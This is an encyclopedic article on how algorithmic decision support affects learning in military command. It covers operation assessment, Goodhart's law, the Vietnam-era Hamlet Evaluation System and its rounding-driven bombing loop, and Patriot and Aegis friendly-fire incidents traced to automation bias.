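# Algorithmic decision support in military command and its effect on organisational learning

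## How a command judges whether its plan is working

Algorithmic decision support in military command is the use of software to gather, rank or interpret information, or to propose actions, while a person formally makes the decision. By the late 1960s, American headquarters in Vietnam were using a computer to score their progress from field reports. Newer systems often include large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to generate answers, summaries and plans in ordinary language. Many of these tools help find targets or move supplies. A growing number compare events with a headquarters' plan, warn when it is missing an objective, and suggest changes.

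Such tools could help with organisational learning, meaning a lasting change in what an organisation knows and does, which survives the departure of individuals. They could also get in the way. A staff that trusts a screen may stop looking for itself, and then nobody notices when the screen is wrong. Which of these happens depends a good deal on a routine much older than the software. The US armed services call it operation assessment. Their shared manual, ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* (2026), describes it as a continuous process of measuring how well military activity is achieving its stated objectives. (ALSSA, the Air Land Sea Space Application Center, writes procedures for all the services.)

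### A supply road, from objective to new orders

Suppose a brigade has to keep an 80-kilometre road open for sixty days so that a garrison at the far end can hold its town. The garrison uses 45 truckloads of supplies a day. The brigade's objective is to get 50 through each day, so that the garrison can store a little. Its staff sketches more than one possible plan, or "course of action", for reaching the objective. One would send everything by a longer mountain track. The commander prefers the road. Engineers will sweep it for mines each dawn, patrols will drive it by day, and an outpost will watch its only bridge.

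This list of tasks rests on guesses about cause and effect: sweeping will keep the road free of mines, and keeping it free of mines will let the trucks through. ALSSA treats every operations plan as a set of causal hypotheses and assessment as a way of testing them.

Before the first convoy leaves, the staff sets its decision points, the moments when the commander expects to choose between options. If fewer than 40 truckloads arrive on each of three consecutive days and the garrison's reserve is below 150, the commander will either reinforce the road or switch to the mountain track. Staffs often keep these conditions in a table called a decision support matrix.

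Engineers log the kilometres they have swept, patrols log what they saw, and the garrison's quartermaster counts trucks. By day 21 only 38 truckloads have arrived on each of the last three days, and the reserve is down to 140. ALSSA calls a gap between forecast and reality a variance, which can be an opportunity as well as a risk. This one is plainly a risk, but the staff cannot tell its cause from the truck count. The staff questions the drivers and learns that the enemy now lays its mines in mid-morning, after the sweep. The commander orders a second sweep at noon, and the staff starts asking for the hour of every mine strike. The manual describes a repeating cycle of six steps, in which the staff chooses an approach, writes an assessment plan, collects information, analyses it, reports to the commander and adapts the operation.

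Software can enter this cycle in four roles:

- **Describing.** It merges the logs and shows 38 truckloads and a reserve of 140 on one screen.
- **Warning.** It checks the thresholds and raises an alert on day 21.
- **Predicting.** It calculates that a shortfall of 7 truckloads a day will empty the reserve in 20 days, on day 41, well before the operation ends.
- **Recommending.** It proposes the noon sweep, or the mountain track.

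A clerk can check a description of current supplies against the quartermaster's ledger in minutes. A prediction of future supplies holds only if consumption and losses continue at their current rates. A recommendation based on that prediction also depends on someone's earlier choice of what counts as a good outcome. An officer who accepts the recommendation therefore accepts many more assumptions than one who reads a map, and cannot see most of them.

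### Two kinds of measure, and Goodhart's law

Kilometres swept is a measure of performance, which indicates whether soldiers carried out a task. Truckloads delivered is a measure of effectiveness, which indicates whether the task brought the objective closer. ALSSA phrases the first as "Are we doing things right?" and the second as "Are we doing the right things?" On day 21 the brigade was still losing trucks, although it had swept all 80 kilometres every morning. According to the manual, this can happen because a force chose the wrong task, did the right task badly, or was countered by the enemy. The sweeping log would look the same whether the plan was good or the enemy had countered it.

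Truckloads are an unusually easy measure of effectiveness, and trust among the villagers along the road would be harder to measure. ALSSA uses tips from local people about the enemy as an example. A rise in tips may show growing trust. A later fall may show that trust has gone, or that few enemy fighters remain to report, and the staff can tell which only by checking how often its troops still meet the enemy. An automatic alert triggered by a decline in tips would go off in both cases.

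If the commander starts ranking the engineer companies by kilometres swept before eight in the morning, the companies will drive faster. The figure will improve, but the sweeping will get worse and more trucks will hit mines. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once an organisation rewards or directs people by it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Proxy failure* (von Gaudecker and Stenhammar) attributes the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern.

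Armed forces constantly run into Goodhart's law. CNA, an American research organisation that works closely with the US Navy, offers a reason in *Goodhart's Law* (2022). Analysts short of time settle for measures of performance, which are easier to collect than measures of effectiveness but also easier to manipulate. Its examples include body counts in Vietnam and the readiness rates of modern fighter aircraft. Several of its remedies take control of the measurement away from the people being measured, such as using data from another organisation, varying the measures at random, and having a team try to cheat a measure before it is adopted. In the road example, using another organisation's data means relying on the garrison's quartermaster rather than on the engineers. Even then, rewarding the number of truckloads would soon lead to half-empty trucks.

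In an early 2026 essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Jahara Matisek and Robert Schafer write that many of the American advisers they interviewed said they trained foreign troops to do well on whatever headquarters measured, so that the advisers could report success in their own teaching. The essay doesn't say how many. Software could unintentionally make this problem worse, because it makes hundreds of performance figures almost effortless to gather and display.

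### Loops, and what it takes to learn

A sound measure does little good if the staff misreads it. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described decisions in conflict as a loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that Boyd cared most about orientation, a step missing from the popular lesson that the side which goes round faster wins. In this step, people turn observations into a picture of the situation, and Boyd traced it to heredity, culture, past experience and unfolding events. Orientation also shapes what they look for next. Engineers who learned their trade against an enemy that laid mines by night will look for mines at dawn, and faster reports may not change when they sweep.

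Critics find Boyd's loop too simple, impossible to test and of little use outside air combat. Its defenders, including Johnson, reply that Boyd meant the loop as an analogy, not a tested model. That defence seems fair, but it limits the conclusions the loop can support. Johnson concludes that AI cannot reliably complement people in understanding a strategic environment, but an analogy cannot establish how staffs and machines perform together.

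The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. Argyris (1977), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, illustrated single-loop learning with a thermostat, which turns the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit while nobody questions the setting. He thought that the overwhelming majority of learning in organisations was single-loop. Double-loop learning revises the goals, measures or assumptions behind the action. The brigade's noon sweep is single-loop. In double-loop learning, the brigade would ask whether the garrison needs 50 truckloads, or whether holding the town is worth the trucks.

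Questions about a plan's assumptions and objectives are hard to raise in a hierarchy. According to Coastal Cluster's summary of Argyris's *Double loop learning in organizations* (1977), double-loop learning requires people to challenge assumptions and objectives openly and to compare rival ideas. Older and more successful organisations face more dilemmas, according to the summary, because they buried their deep-seated issues long ago. This may apply to many armies, since most are old and many remember themselves as successful.

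*What is Double-Loop Learning?* explains the two loops with the same phrases that ALSSA uses for the two measures, "doing things right" and "doing the right things", but the loops and the measures do not correspond exactly. A measure of effectiveness can show that trucks are not arriving, and the commander can still respond with more of the same sweeping. The learning becomes double-loop when the commander is willing to reconsider the plan. ALSSA allows for this, since the recommendations it lists include changing critical assumptions, end states and the assessment plan itself. An alert tied to a threshold of 40 truckloads does not help the commander reconsider the plan, because someone chose that threshold beforehand.

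Adaptation is a change in tactics, organisation or plans made in response to experience or to the enemy. The noon sweep counts as adaptation even if everyone forgets it within a month. It becomes organisational learning when the next brigade also sweeps at noon. *An Adaptive, Innovative ADF*, an article about the Australian Defence Force, reviews research on how such changes spread, including Michael Hunzeker's argument that Germany adapted faster than Britain or France in the First World War partly because its General Staff collected lessons from front-line units and passed them on quickly. Hunzeker favours giving units some freedom to experiment while keeping training and doctrine centralised. The article adds that most experiments will fail, so units will run few of them if the army punishes honest failure.

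The historians Eliot Cohen and John Gooch classified military disasters by type of failure in *Military Misfortunes* (1990). Doughty's (1990) review of the book lists three basic failures: to learn, to anticipate and to adapt. Two together make an "aggregate" failure and all three a "catastrophic" one. A brigade fails to learn if an earlier unit recorded that the enemy mined the same road in mid-morning and nobody read the file. It fails to adapt if it keeps sweeping only at dawn after the enemy has changed its hours. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Anatomy of the Long War's Failings* (2009) describes anticipation as largely peacetime work, the effort to discern trends and the impact of new technologies. A brigade fails to anticipate if it never considered attack drones, although the enemy had spent a year buying them. Software that compares events with the plan can help mainly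 with adapting, because learning requires the earlier unit's file and anticipating requires somebody to think of what the plan leaves out.

### Why assessment was already hard

Analysts thought operational assessment was going badly long before headquarters had language models. *An Alternative Approach for Operational Assessment* (Zvijac, 2012), a CNA paper, starts from the observation that few senior leaders found assessments useful. Commanders ignored them, so staffs assigned few, poorly trained people to the work, and the resulting assessments gave commanders no reason to change their minds.

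The metrics were part of the problem. Staffs compiled dozens of indicators, and Zvijac thought having too many was as unhelpful as having none. Measures of effectiveness were often ambiguous or impossible for a headquarters to observe. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American forces were to hand over to civilians once conditions were "better", which nobody could define. Off Somalia the figures were clear (pirate attacks, interdictions, prosecutions), but they did not help a commander decide where to put the ships.

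Standard methods assumed that a campaign moves in a line towards a fixed end state, in surroundings that the commander can control. Some analysts also read everything an opponent did as a response to American action. Zvijac's cases did not fit these assumptions. In Somalia in the early 1990s, famine relief ended in a failed attack on a warlord. In Libya in 2011, planners had confusing guidance on whether the aim was to protect civilians or to change the regime, and each aim needed its own measures of success. Software that calculates how far a campaign has departed from its plan has the same problem, because it keeps measuring against the old end state after the end state has changed.

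Zvijac proposed dropping the fixed end state and using measures of performance to judge, one short step at a time, whether conditions were improving. Zvijac argued that situations stay fairly stable over short periods, so well-chosen inputs can stand in for results nobody can measure. On the road, that was true until the enemy changed its hours, and the sweeping log would never have shown the change. CNA's 2022 report instead recommends measures of effectiveness wherever practicable. This advice is better for detecting that a plan has stopped working, though Zvijac is right that a staff often cannot get the figure it wants.

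The way staffs present assessments also introduces errors. They often rate each line of a plan red, amber or green, convert the colours into numbers, average them and turn the result back into a colour. A computer can do this for a whole theatre every morning. ALSSA calls the practice "color math" and considers the average meaningless and misleading, because the distance between amber and green is undefined. Its rule of thumb is to doubt any number whose unit the assessor cannot name.

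CNA's *Are we winning?* (2014), a history of American assessment practice, finds that demand for assessment rises when progress is hard to see. In those conditions, some commanders chose metrics and shaped assessments to support the message they wanted policymakers to hear. Moten's *Military Assessment Fundamentals* (2025) still described the practice as uneven and traditional measurement as focused largely on performance.

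### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

A command that uses decision support also has to judge how far to trust the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow that output, or to assume all is well when the machine gives no warning, despite contrary evidence or without checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject machine advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Both can occur in the same headquarters. Officers may ignore a real alarm if they have already responded to three false ones that week.

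Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, and experimenters have measured both. Psychologists call acting on a wrong alert an error of commission. For example, the brigade's software misreads a duplicated report and issues an alert that the bridge is down, and the duty officer sends the convoy up the mountain track without calling the outpost that can see the bridge. Missing a problem because no alert came is an error of omission. For example, a programmer has set the software to count trucks leaving the port rather than trucks arriving, so no alert comes, and the duty officer concludes that supply is fine despite a worried message from the garrison.

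A false alert usually leaves evidence. If the software wrongly reports that a bridge has been destroyed, someone at an outpost can report that it is still standing, and a technician can trace the error to a duplicated report. Acting on the alert can destroy this evidence, for example if the brigade fires a missile. When the software fails to issue an alert, there is no event to investigate, so the brigade will discover the omission only if someone who does not depend on the software, such as a quartermaster with a ledger, keeps a separate count and can get commanders to listen.

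## The Hamlet Evaluation System in the Vietnam War

The Hamlet Evaluation System was a regular survey of security and living conditions across South Vietnam, scored by computer to measure American progress in the war. A hamlet could be a few houses among rice fields or a whole urban district. Several hamlets made up a village, and the country had about 12,000 hamlets. American advisers began grading them in 1967. By 1970, officers planning air strikes were also using the grades.

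### Letter grades from district advisers

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, had applied statistical analysis to management at the Ford Motor Company, where he became president. At the Pentagon he surrounded himself with analysts from the Rand Corporation and launched a series of data systems to follow the war. Clerks punched field reports into mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) lists the figures that the armed services favoured: for the Army, enemy bodies, days of large-scale operations, ammunition fired and the ratio of American to enemy deaths; for the Air Force, sorties flown and tons of bombs dropped. Most of these measured performance. The body count was also subject to Goodhart's law. In 1970 the Army's general counsel saw "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that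 stressing it led troops to break the rules on whom they could attack.

None of these figures showed whether the South Vietnamese government was gaining ground in the countryside. In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a computerised way to measure progress in "pacification". According to Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*, he had been impressed by a paper system that the US Marines developed in 1965. It covered the insurgents' organisation and villagers' attitudes to the government, and he wanted the same for every hamlet. *Computing War Narratives* (Young, 2017) quotes a history in which the CIA received the order on a Monday and by Friday gave McNamara a proposal, which he approved immediately.

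The new system rated pacification with a single letter, although nobody had settled what that letter should measure. As Young notes, some Americans took pacification to mean controlling the population, and others took it to mean winning the population's allegiance. They also disagreed about whether it was a short military operation or long-term development.

From January 1967, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet once a month, from A for the most secure to E for the least. The first form had eighteen questions on matters such as insurgent attacks, schools and medical care. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, told reporters that the computer could give "answers of any kind". Young cites an estimate that the system produced about 90,000 pages a month.

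Belcher calls the advisers "embodied sensors". The US military's electronic sensors could detect movement along a jungle trail, but not a farmer's opinion of the government. The advisers often could not detect it either, because few of them spoke Vietnamese well. They depended on interpreters and on local officials, who had an interest in making their own government's work look good.

In August 1967 the research firm Simulmatics began checking the grades in the field. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) describes how American analysts questioned advisers in forty districts while Vietnamese students interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The analysts turned the interviews into ratings on the advisers' scale and compared the two sets. The advisers' ratings correlated at 0.35 with those based on hamlet chiefs' answers and at only 0.07 with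 those based on residents' answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For security alone, the correlation was higher, at 0.53 with both the chiefs' and the analysts' ratings.

Advisers with language training matched the analysts' ratings in 14 of 16 districts, and those without it in 6 of 12. Of the five advisers who had eighty or more hamlets to grade, two matched. These numbers are small, and Pool and colleagues said that they had tested reliability, not validity. They could check whether observers agreed with each other, but no independent measure of pacification existed to compare the ratings with. They judged the system sound for following trends nationally and down to the district level, but not reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet.

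According to Dell and Querubin, two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' grades did not always correlate well with conditions on the ground. The government hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective grading system.

### From 169 answers to one grade

Under the revised system, which began in July 1969, advisers no longer chose the grade. They and their subordinates answered 169 questions on security, politics and the economy, most of them quarterly, and a mainframe calculated the grade from the answers. The designers sorted most of the questions into nineteen groups, or "submodels", and the computer scored each group separately.

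The computer started each submodel from a "flat prior", giving the hamlet a 20 per cent chance of belonging to each of five classes from A to E. It then used Bayes' rule to revise those chances after each of the adviser's answers. It multiplied the current chance of each class by the probability that a hamlet of that class would produce that answer, then rescaled the five results so that they added up to 100 per cent.

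This example uses the system's real method with invented questions and probabilities. A submodel has just two questions, and the adviser reports that no armed insurgents entered the hamlet last month and that the hamlet chief sleeps at home.

| Class | Points | Chance at start | Probability of "no insurgents" | Chance after first answer | Probability of "chief sleeps at home" | Chance after both |
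|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20% | 0.8 | 40% | 0.9 | 60% |
| B | 4 | 20% | 0.6 | 30% | 0.6 | 30% |
| C | 3 | 20% | 0.3 | 15% | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 0.2 | 10% | 0.1 | 1.7% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 0.1 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.8% |

For class A, the first step is to multiply 20 per cent by 0.8, which gives 16 per cent. The five products add up to 40 per cent, and dividing 16 by 40 gives class A a chance of 40 per cent. After both answers, the computer multiplies each class's points by its chance and adds the results: 5 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.075 + 2 × 0.017 + 1 × 0.008 ≈ 4.47. It rounds this to 4, so the submodel's grade is a B, even though A is by far the most likely class.

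The rounding could give practically identical hamlets different grades. In Dell and Querubin's example, a score of 4.4999 became a 4, or B, while 4.5001 became a 5, or A.

A set of rules then merged the nineteen rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one was left. To merge two scores, the computer averaged them and rounded down, so an A and a B made a B. The rules for three scores were less regular. If a hamlet's overall grade came from only two submodels, scores of 4.7 and 4.49 would produce a B, while 4.7 and 4.5 would produce an A. Planners received only the final grade for each hamlet. The mainframe neither printed nor saved the decimals, so nobody reading a B could tell whether the hamlet was close to an A or to a C.

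### "There are no experts"

The result depends on the probabilities in the table. If someone had put the probability that the chief of a class C hamlet sleeps at home at 0.2 instead of 0.3, the score would have been just over 4.5, and the hamlet would have got an A for the same two answers.

For one of the submodels, the designers got these figures by surveying military field officers, who were told that they had been selected "to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". Their replies varied widely. In a draft of their paper, Dell and Querubin (2016) add that the probabilities the officers gave for all the possible answers to a question often didn't sum to one when they should have. John Penquite, the architect of the design, wrote that he had changed his mind and now believed "there are no experts" on Vietnam.

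The designers discarded figures more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. This produced a single number for every entry, but averaging could not make up for what the officers did not know. The same question could carry different probabilities in different submodels. The consulting firm also ran out of time to work out how to combine the submodels and, according to the draft, wrote the rules hastily.

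Even so, the scores were informative. Dell and Querubin report that large movements in a hamlet's score correlated strongly with changes in its security. But an officer's guess or a hurried rule could easily account for a difference of a tenth of a point, which was enough to change the grade.

### From a grade to an air strike

The revised system was a pilot in 1969, when the computer calculated scores but nobody sent them to planners, who had access to them only after that. Much about how planners chose targets remains secret, but declassified Air Force histories list hamlet security among the factors they considered when assigning the week's preplanned missions. They also considered the military goals for the region, the safety of friendly troops, the position of combat battalions and the enemy's movements.

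Over half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence. Corps commanders planned most strikes in advance, under a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions before assigning a sortie, but as the air war grew, the military shortened this procedure so that they could assign more sorties. Planners therefore received the hamlet grades when they had many aircraft to send and needed less justification for each sortie.

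The Hamlet Evaluation System was decision support in the ordinary sense, because people chose the targets. Dell and Querubin think a better grade made planners less likely to target a hamlet when they were unsure about it.

### A natural experiment in the rounding

It is hard to tell whether the bombing worked by simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets. Planners targeted places where the insurgents, the Viet Cong, were already strong, so bombed hamlets would look worse whatever effect the bombing had. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by comparing hamlets whose scores fell just above and just below the point where rounding changed the grade. A hamlet at 4.49 and a hamlet at 4.51 had almost the same answers on the questionnaire, and which one received the lower grade was largely a matter of chance. If the lower grade led to more bombing, later differences between the two groups should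 be due to the bombing.

To do this, they had to recover the missing decimals. They found the tables of probabilities among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington, and the advisers' answers on computer tapes in the National Archives. They recalculated every score and measured how far each hamlet's score was from the nearest grade boundary. Each hamlet entered the sample only once, the first time its score came close to a boundary.

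Hamlets just below a boundary got more strikes than those just above it. In the following quarter, the share of months in which bombs or shells hit near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher for them, against an average of 28 per cent. The data combine air strikes and artillery, but ground troops did not respond to the score at first, so aircraft probably account for most of the difference. The two groups had looked alike before the computer assigned the grades. The pilot year, 1969, served as a placebo test because planners could not see the grades then. The gap did not appear that year, as it should have if something other than the grade were driving the strikes.

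The chance of a strike changed more at some grade boundaries than at others. A hamlet that barely made an A had about a 5 per cent chance of a strike in a given month, compared with about 10 per cent for one that barely missed it. Between D and E, the chance rose from about 55 per cent to nearly 75 per cent. There was no visible jump between C and D.

The consequences were bad for the side doing the bombing. Dell and Querubin express them as the effect of moving from no strikes at all to the average level:

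| Outcome | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Village has an active guerrilla squad | +27 |
| Viet Cong's political branch is active | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | −16 |
| Residents take part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

On average, 38 per cent of villages had an active guerrilla squad, so a rise of 27 percentage points is very large. The squads consisted of local people, so the bombing is unlikely to have merely moved fighters in from elsewhere. The bombing also left more posts empty on the village committees that ran public services.

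The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Falling just below a boundary changed a hamlet's exposure to strikes by about five points, and the table scales that up to a change of more than twenty-five, assuming that the effect grows in proportion. The estimates also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of the grade. They do not show what strikes achieved where planners had good intelligence about an important target and would have bombed anyway. Bombardment also does not always backfire. Dell and Querubin cite Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, in which insurgent attacks fell in villages that Russian forces had shelled.

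A second comparison in the paper supports the first. The Marines commanded South Vietnam's northernmost military region, and the Army commanded the region next to it. The Marines put more emphasis on aid and on small units living among villagers, while the Army put more on firepower. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer insurgent attacks, and people there were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two services differed in other ways and the survey results cover places up to 100 kilometres from the boundary.

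### Did advisers inflate the ratings?

The best-known criticism of the system comes from David Donovan, who watched advisers collect the data during his tour in Vietnam. In a 1985 memoir, he wrote that they were overworked, that they delegated the job or rushed it, and that they inflated their answers over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste and delegation were plausibly common, but they counter the charge of inflation by pointing out that scores tended to get worse over the years they studied. This trend rules out the idea that advisers everywhere reported steady success, though conditions may still have worsened faster than the scores did.

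Pool and colleagues also found some support for the older letter grades, which did not drift upward over an adviser's tour. All forty advisers interviewed, who were promised anonymity, said they had tried to report honestly, and only one said his ratings depended on how his superior would take them. Two mentioned unsuccessful pressure from Vietnamese officials. These interviews are weak evidence, because an adviser who had slanted his reports might have said the same. The comparison with outside analysts' ratings is stronger evidence. In 28 districts, the advisers' ratings matched the analysts' in 20, were higher in 7 and were lower in 1. The advisers were optimistic mostly about development (schools, health care, public works) rather than security. This optimism may have been unintentional, since an officer could see a new school but be unable to ask the parents whether it had a teacher.

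The same study advised commanders to take more interest in the reports, but warned that advisers might interpret this as a call to show progress. It also recommended that the Army judge advisers on candour and accuracy. The revised system did make cheating harder, because the probabilities were secret and an adviser could not work out which answer would raise a hamlet to the next grade, but he could still make his answers a little more favourable overall.

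Several outcomes in the bombing study come from the same questionnaire as the score, and advisers might have reported more insurgents in bombed hamlets to justify the bombs, or fewer to show that they had worked. Dell and Querubin therefore checked other records. Military logs show that over the course of the war American troops fought more often near the hamlets that had been bombed more. In opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a boundary thought worse of the local police and reported more Viet Cong terrorism. South Vietnamese staff continued collecting the data for a year after the Americans had left, and the effect of the bombing in that year was statistically indistinguishable from the earlier one. Independent records would be unlikely to agree like this if the advisers had made the pattern up. On security, at least, the system seems to have been a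 noisy but usable source.

### The loop between score and response

The system did harm even when its data were accurate. For example, two neighbouring hamlets might score 4.4999 and 4.5001. The first would get a B, making it more likely than the second to be hit by air strikes over the next three months. If a bomb killed a farmer's family, some of his neighbours might join the guerrillas. The adviser would correctly record the new guerrilla squad, and the hamlet's score would fall at the end of the quarter. A planner would then see the hamlet as less secure and have a reason to send more aircraft.

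Dell and Querubin find this loop in the data. Bombing in one quarter worsened security, which lowered the next score and made further bombing more likely. For hamlets that fell just below a boundary once, the share of months with strikes was on average 4.4 percentage points higher for the rest of American involvement in the war, so the rounding of a score in 1970 could still lead to bombing in 1972.

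A hamlet's grade could fall for at least two reasons. The insurgents might be gaining, so that the hamlet needed more force, or the force already used might be helping them. The grade was the same in both cases, and nothing in the process that Dell and Querubin reconstruct required anyone to find out which explanation was true. This was single-loop learning in which the correction made the problem worse. More accurate reports would not have helped, because recording the damage more faithfully would have led commanders to order further airstrikes sooner.

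The military could have checked whether bombing improved security, because the same tapes held questionnaire answers on security and on whether bombs or shells had fallen near people's homes in the past month. A simple table would have suggested the right answer: Dell and Querubin get similar estimates when they just correlate bombing with later security, without using the rounding boundaries. An officer could fairly have dismissed such a table because planners chose to bomb places that were already insecure. Answering that objection required the decimals that the mainframe discarded. If somebody had saved them, analysts in Saigon could have compared near-identical hamlets on either side of a boundary during the war.

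The historian Gregory Daddis, whom Dell and Querubin quote, thinks the main failing was in how officials used the data, rather than a lack of effort in collecting it. In his view, they relied too much on summary statistics and did not interpret carefully what the data implied about whether their policies worked. Komer wrote in 1970 that the full use of the system might have to be left "to the academic community". The data tapes probably survived only because of a subpoena in a lawsuit involving IBM.

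McNamara had come to doubt the war well before the revised scoring began in 1969. He began encouraging President Johnson to plan a way out as early as 1966, as unfavourable evidence mounted, and eventually concluded that the bombing had achieved nothing. He did not say so publicly, and his influence within the administration shrank before he left office in 1968.

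## Patriot and Aegis: two services, two ways of using automated air defence

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and Aegis is the combat system that many US Navy warships use for the same purpose. In both, radar tracks nearby aircraft and missiles, and software helps classify each track as friendly, unknown or hostile. An air-defence crew may have a minute to question a label, far less than the days that planners in Vietnam had to question a hamlet's grade. A wrong label can lead the crew to shoot down friendly aircraft.

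*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation's rules and training can make automation bias more or less likely. It describes the US Army, which operates Patriot, as tending to trust the machine, and the US Navy, which operates Aegis, as tending to trust its sailors. Both services have shot down aircraft by mistake.

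### What the software decides and what a crew can stop

Both systems sort tracks by position, speed, electronic emissions and a radio check called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The ground station or ship sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. If there is no answer, the aircraft may be an enemy, a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, or a receiver may lack the right codes.

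Kahn and colleagues set out how much of the work each crew can hand over:

| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | By hand, or by software in automatic identification mode | By hand, or by software under separate rules for IFF checks, identities and clutter |
| Picking out threats for the crew to engage | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" rules |
| Firing unless somebody intervenes | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" rules |

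The middle row is decision support. In the bottom row the crew has only a veto.

The two systems differ more than the table shows. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace. Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Aegis crews, by contrast, can switch on identification rules one at a time.

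### A Tornado over Kuwait

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, checked the track for an IFF reply, got none, and fired. They had complied with their rules of engagement, and the American investigation found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado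 Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Patriot crew's check could hardly have exposed the mistake, because it relied on the same missing IFF reply that the software had already counted as one of the signs of a hostile missile. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the aircrew had no warning of it. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

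Other checks were missing too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The people who wrote the return procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and the inquiry wanted a narrower one based on what Iraq was known to have.

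Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two may be counting from different moments, but the British figure has better support, since the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and American witness statements, and FlightGlobal also reports just under a minute. Ten seconds is too short to get a second opinion, but if the crew had a minute, waiting might have helped, because the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

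Waiting went against the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. FlightGlobal adds that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before.

### The precaution that failed

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted each launch checked first, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. This let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. On 24 March a Patriot battery locked its radar on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired first and disabled the battery. Nobody on the ground was hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

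On 2 April the standby arrangement itself contributed to a death. Hawley gives the sequence:

1. The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later put down to electromagnetic interference.
2. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare.
3. The batteries below were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
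4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile, and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. The official summary, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, gives a different account of the error, in which two batteries misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers violated standard launch procedures. In either account, agreement between the batteries was weak confirmation if the same interference or software had misled both. Hawley thinks the tactical director did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight.

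The standby order is a clear case of single-loop learning. Commanders added a step before firing, but the classification software and the automatic mode did not change. The new step gave an ordinary order a second meaning that the person giving it did not intend.

### How the Army came to trust Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and none caused damage or deaths. But over the same thirty days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The board called the operating protocol "largely automatic", suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

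Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But American Patriot units made only eleven engagements in the war, so the same two errors amount to 18 per cent of their engagements. Mistakes can make up a large share of launches even when a classifier is very rarely wrong, because almost everything it classifies is friendly.

The Army was more careful when it first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, telling crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley dates the change to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds that flew too fast for step-by-step human control made automatic mode attractive. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made it the default.

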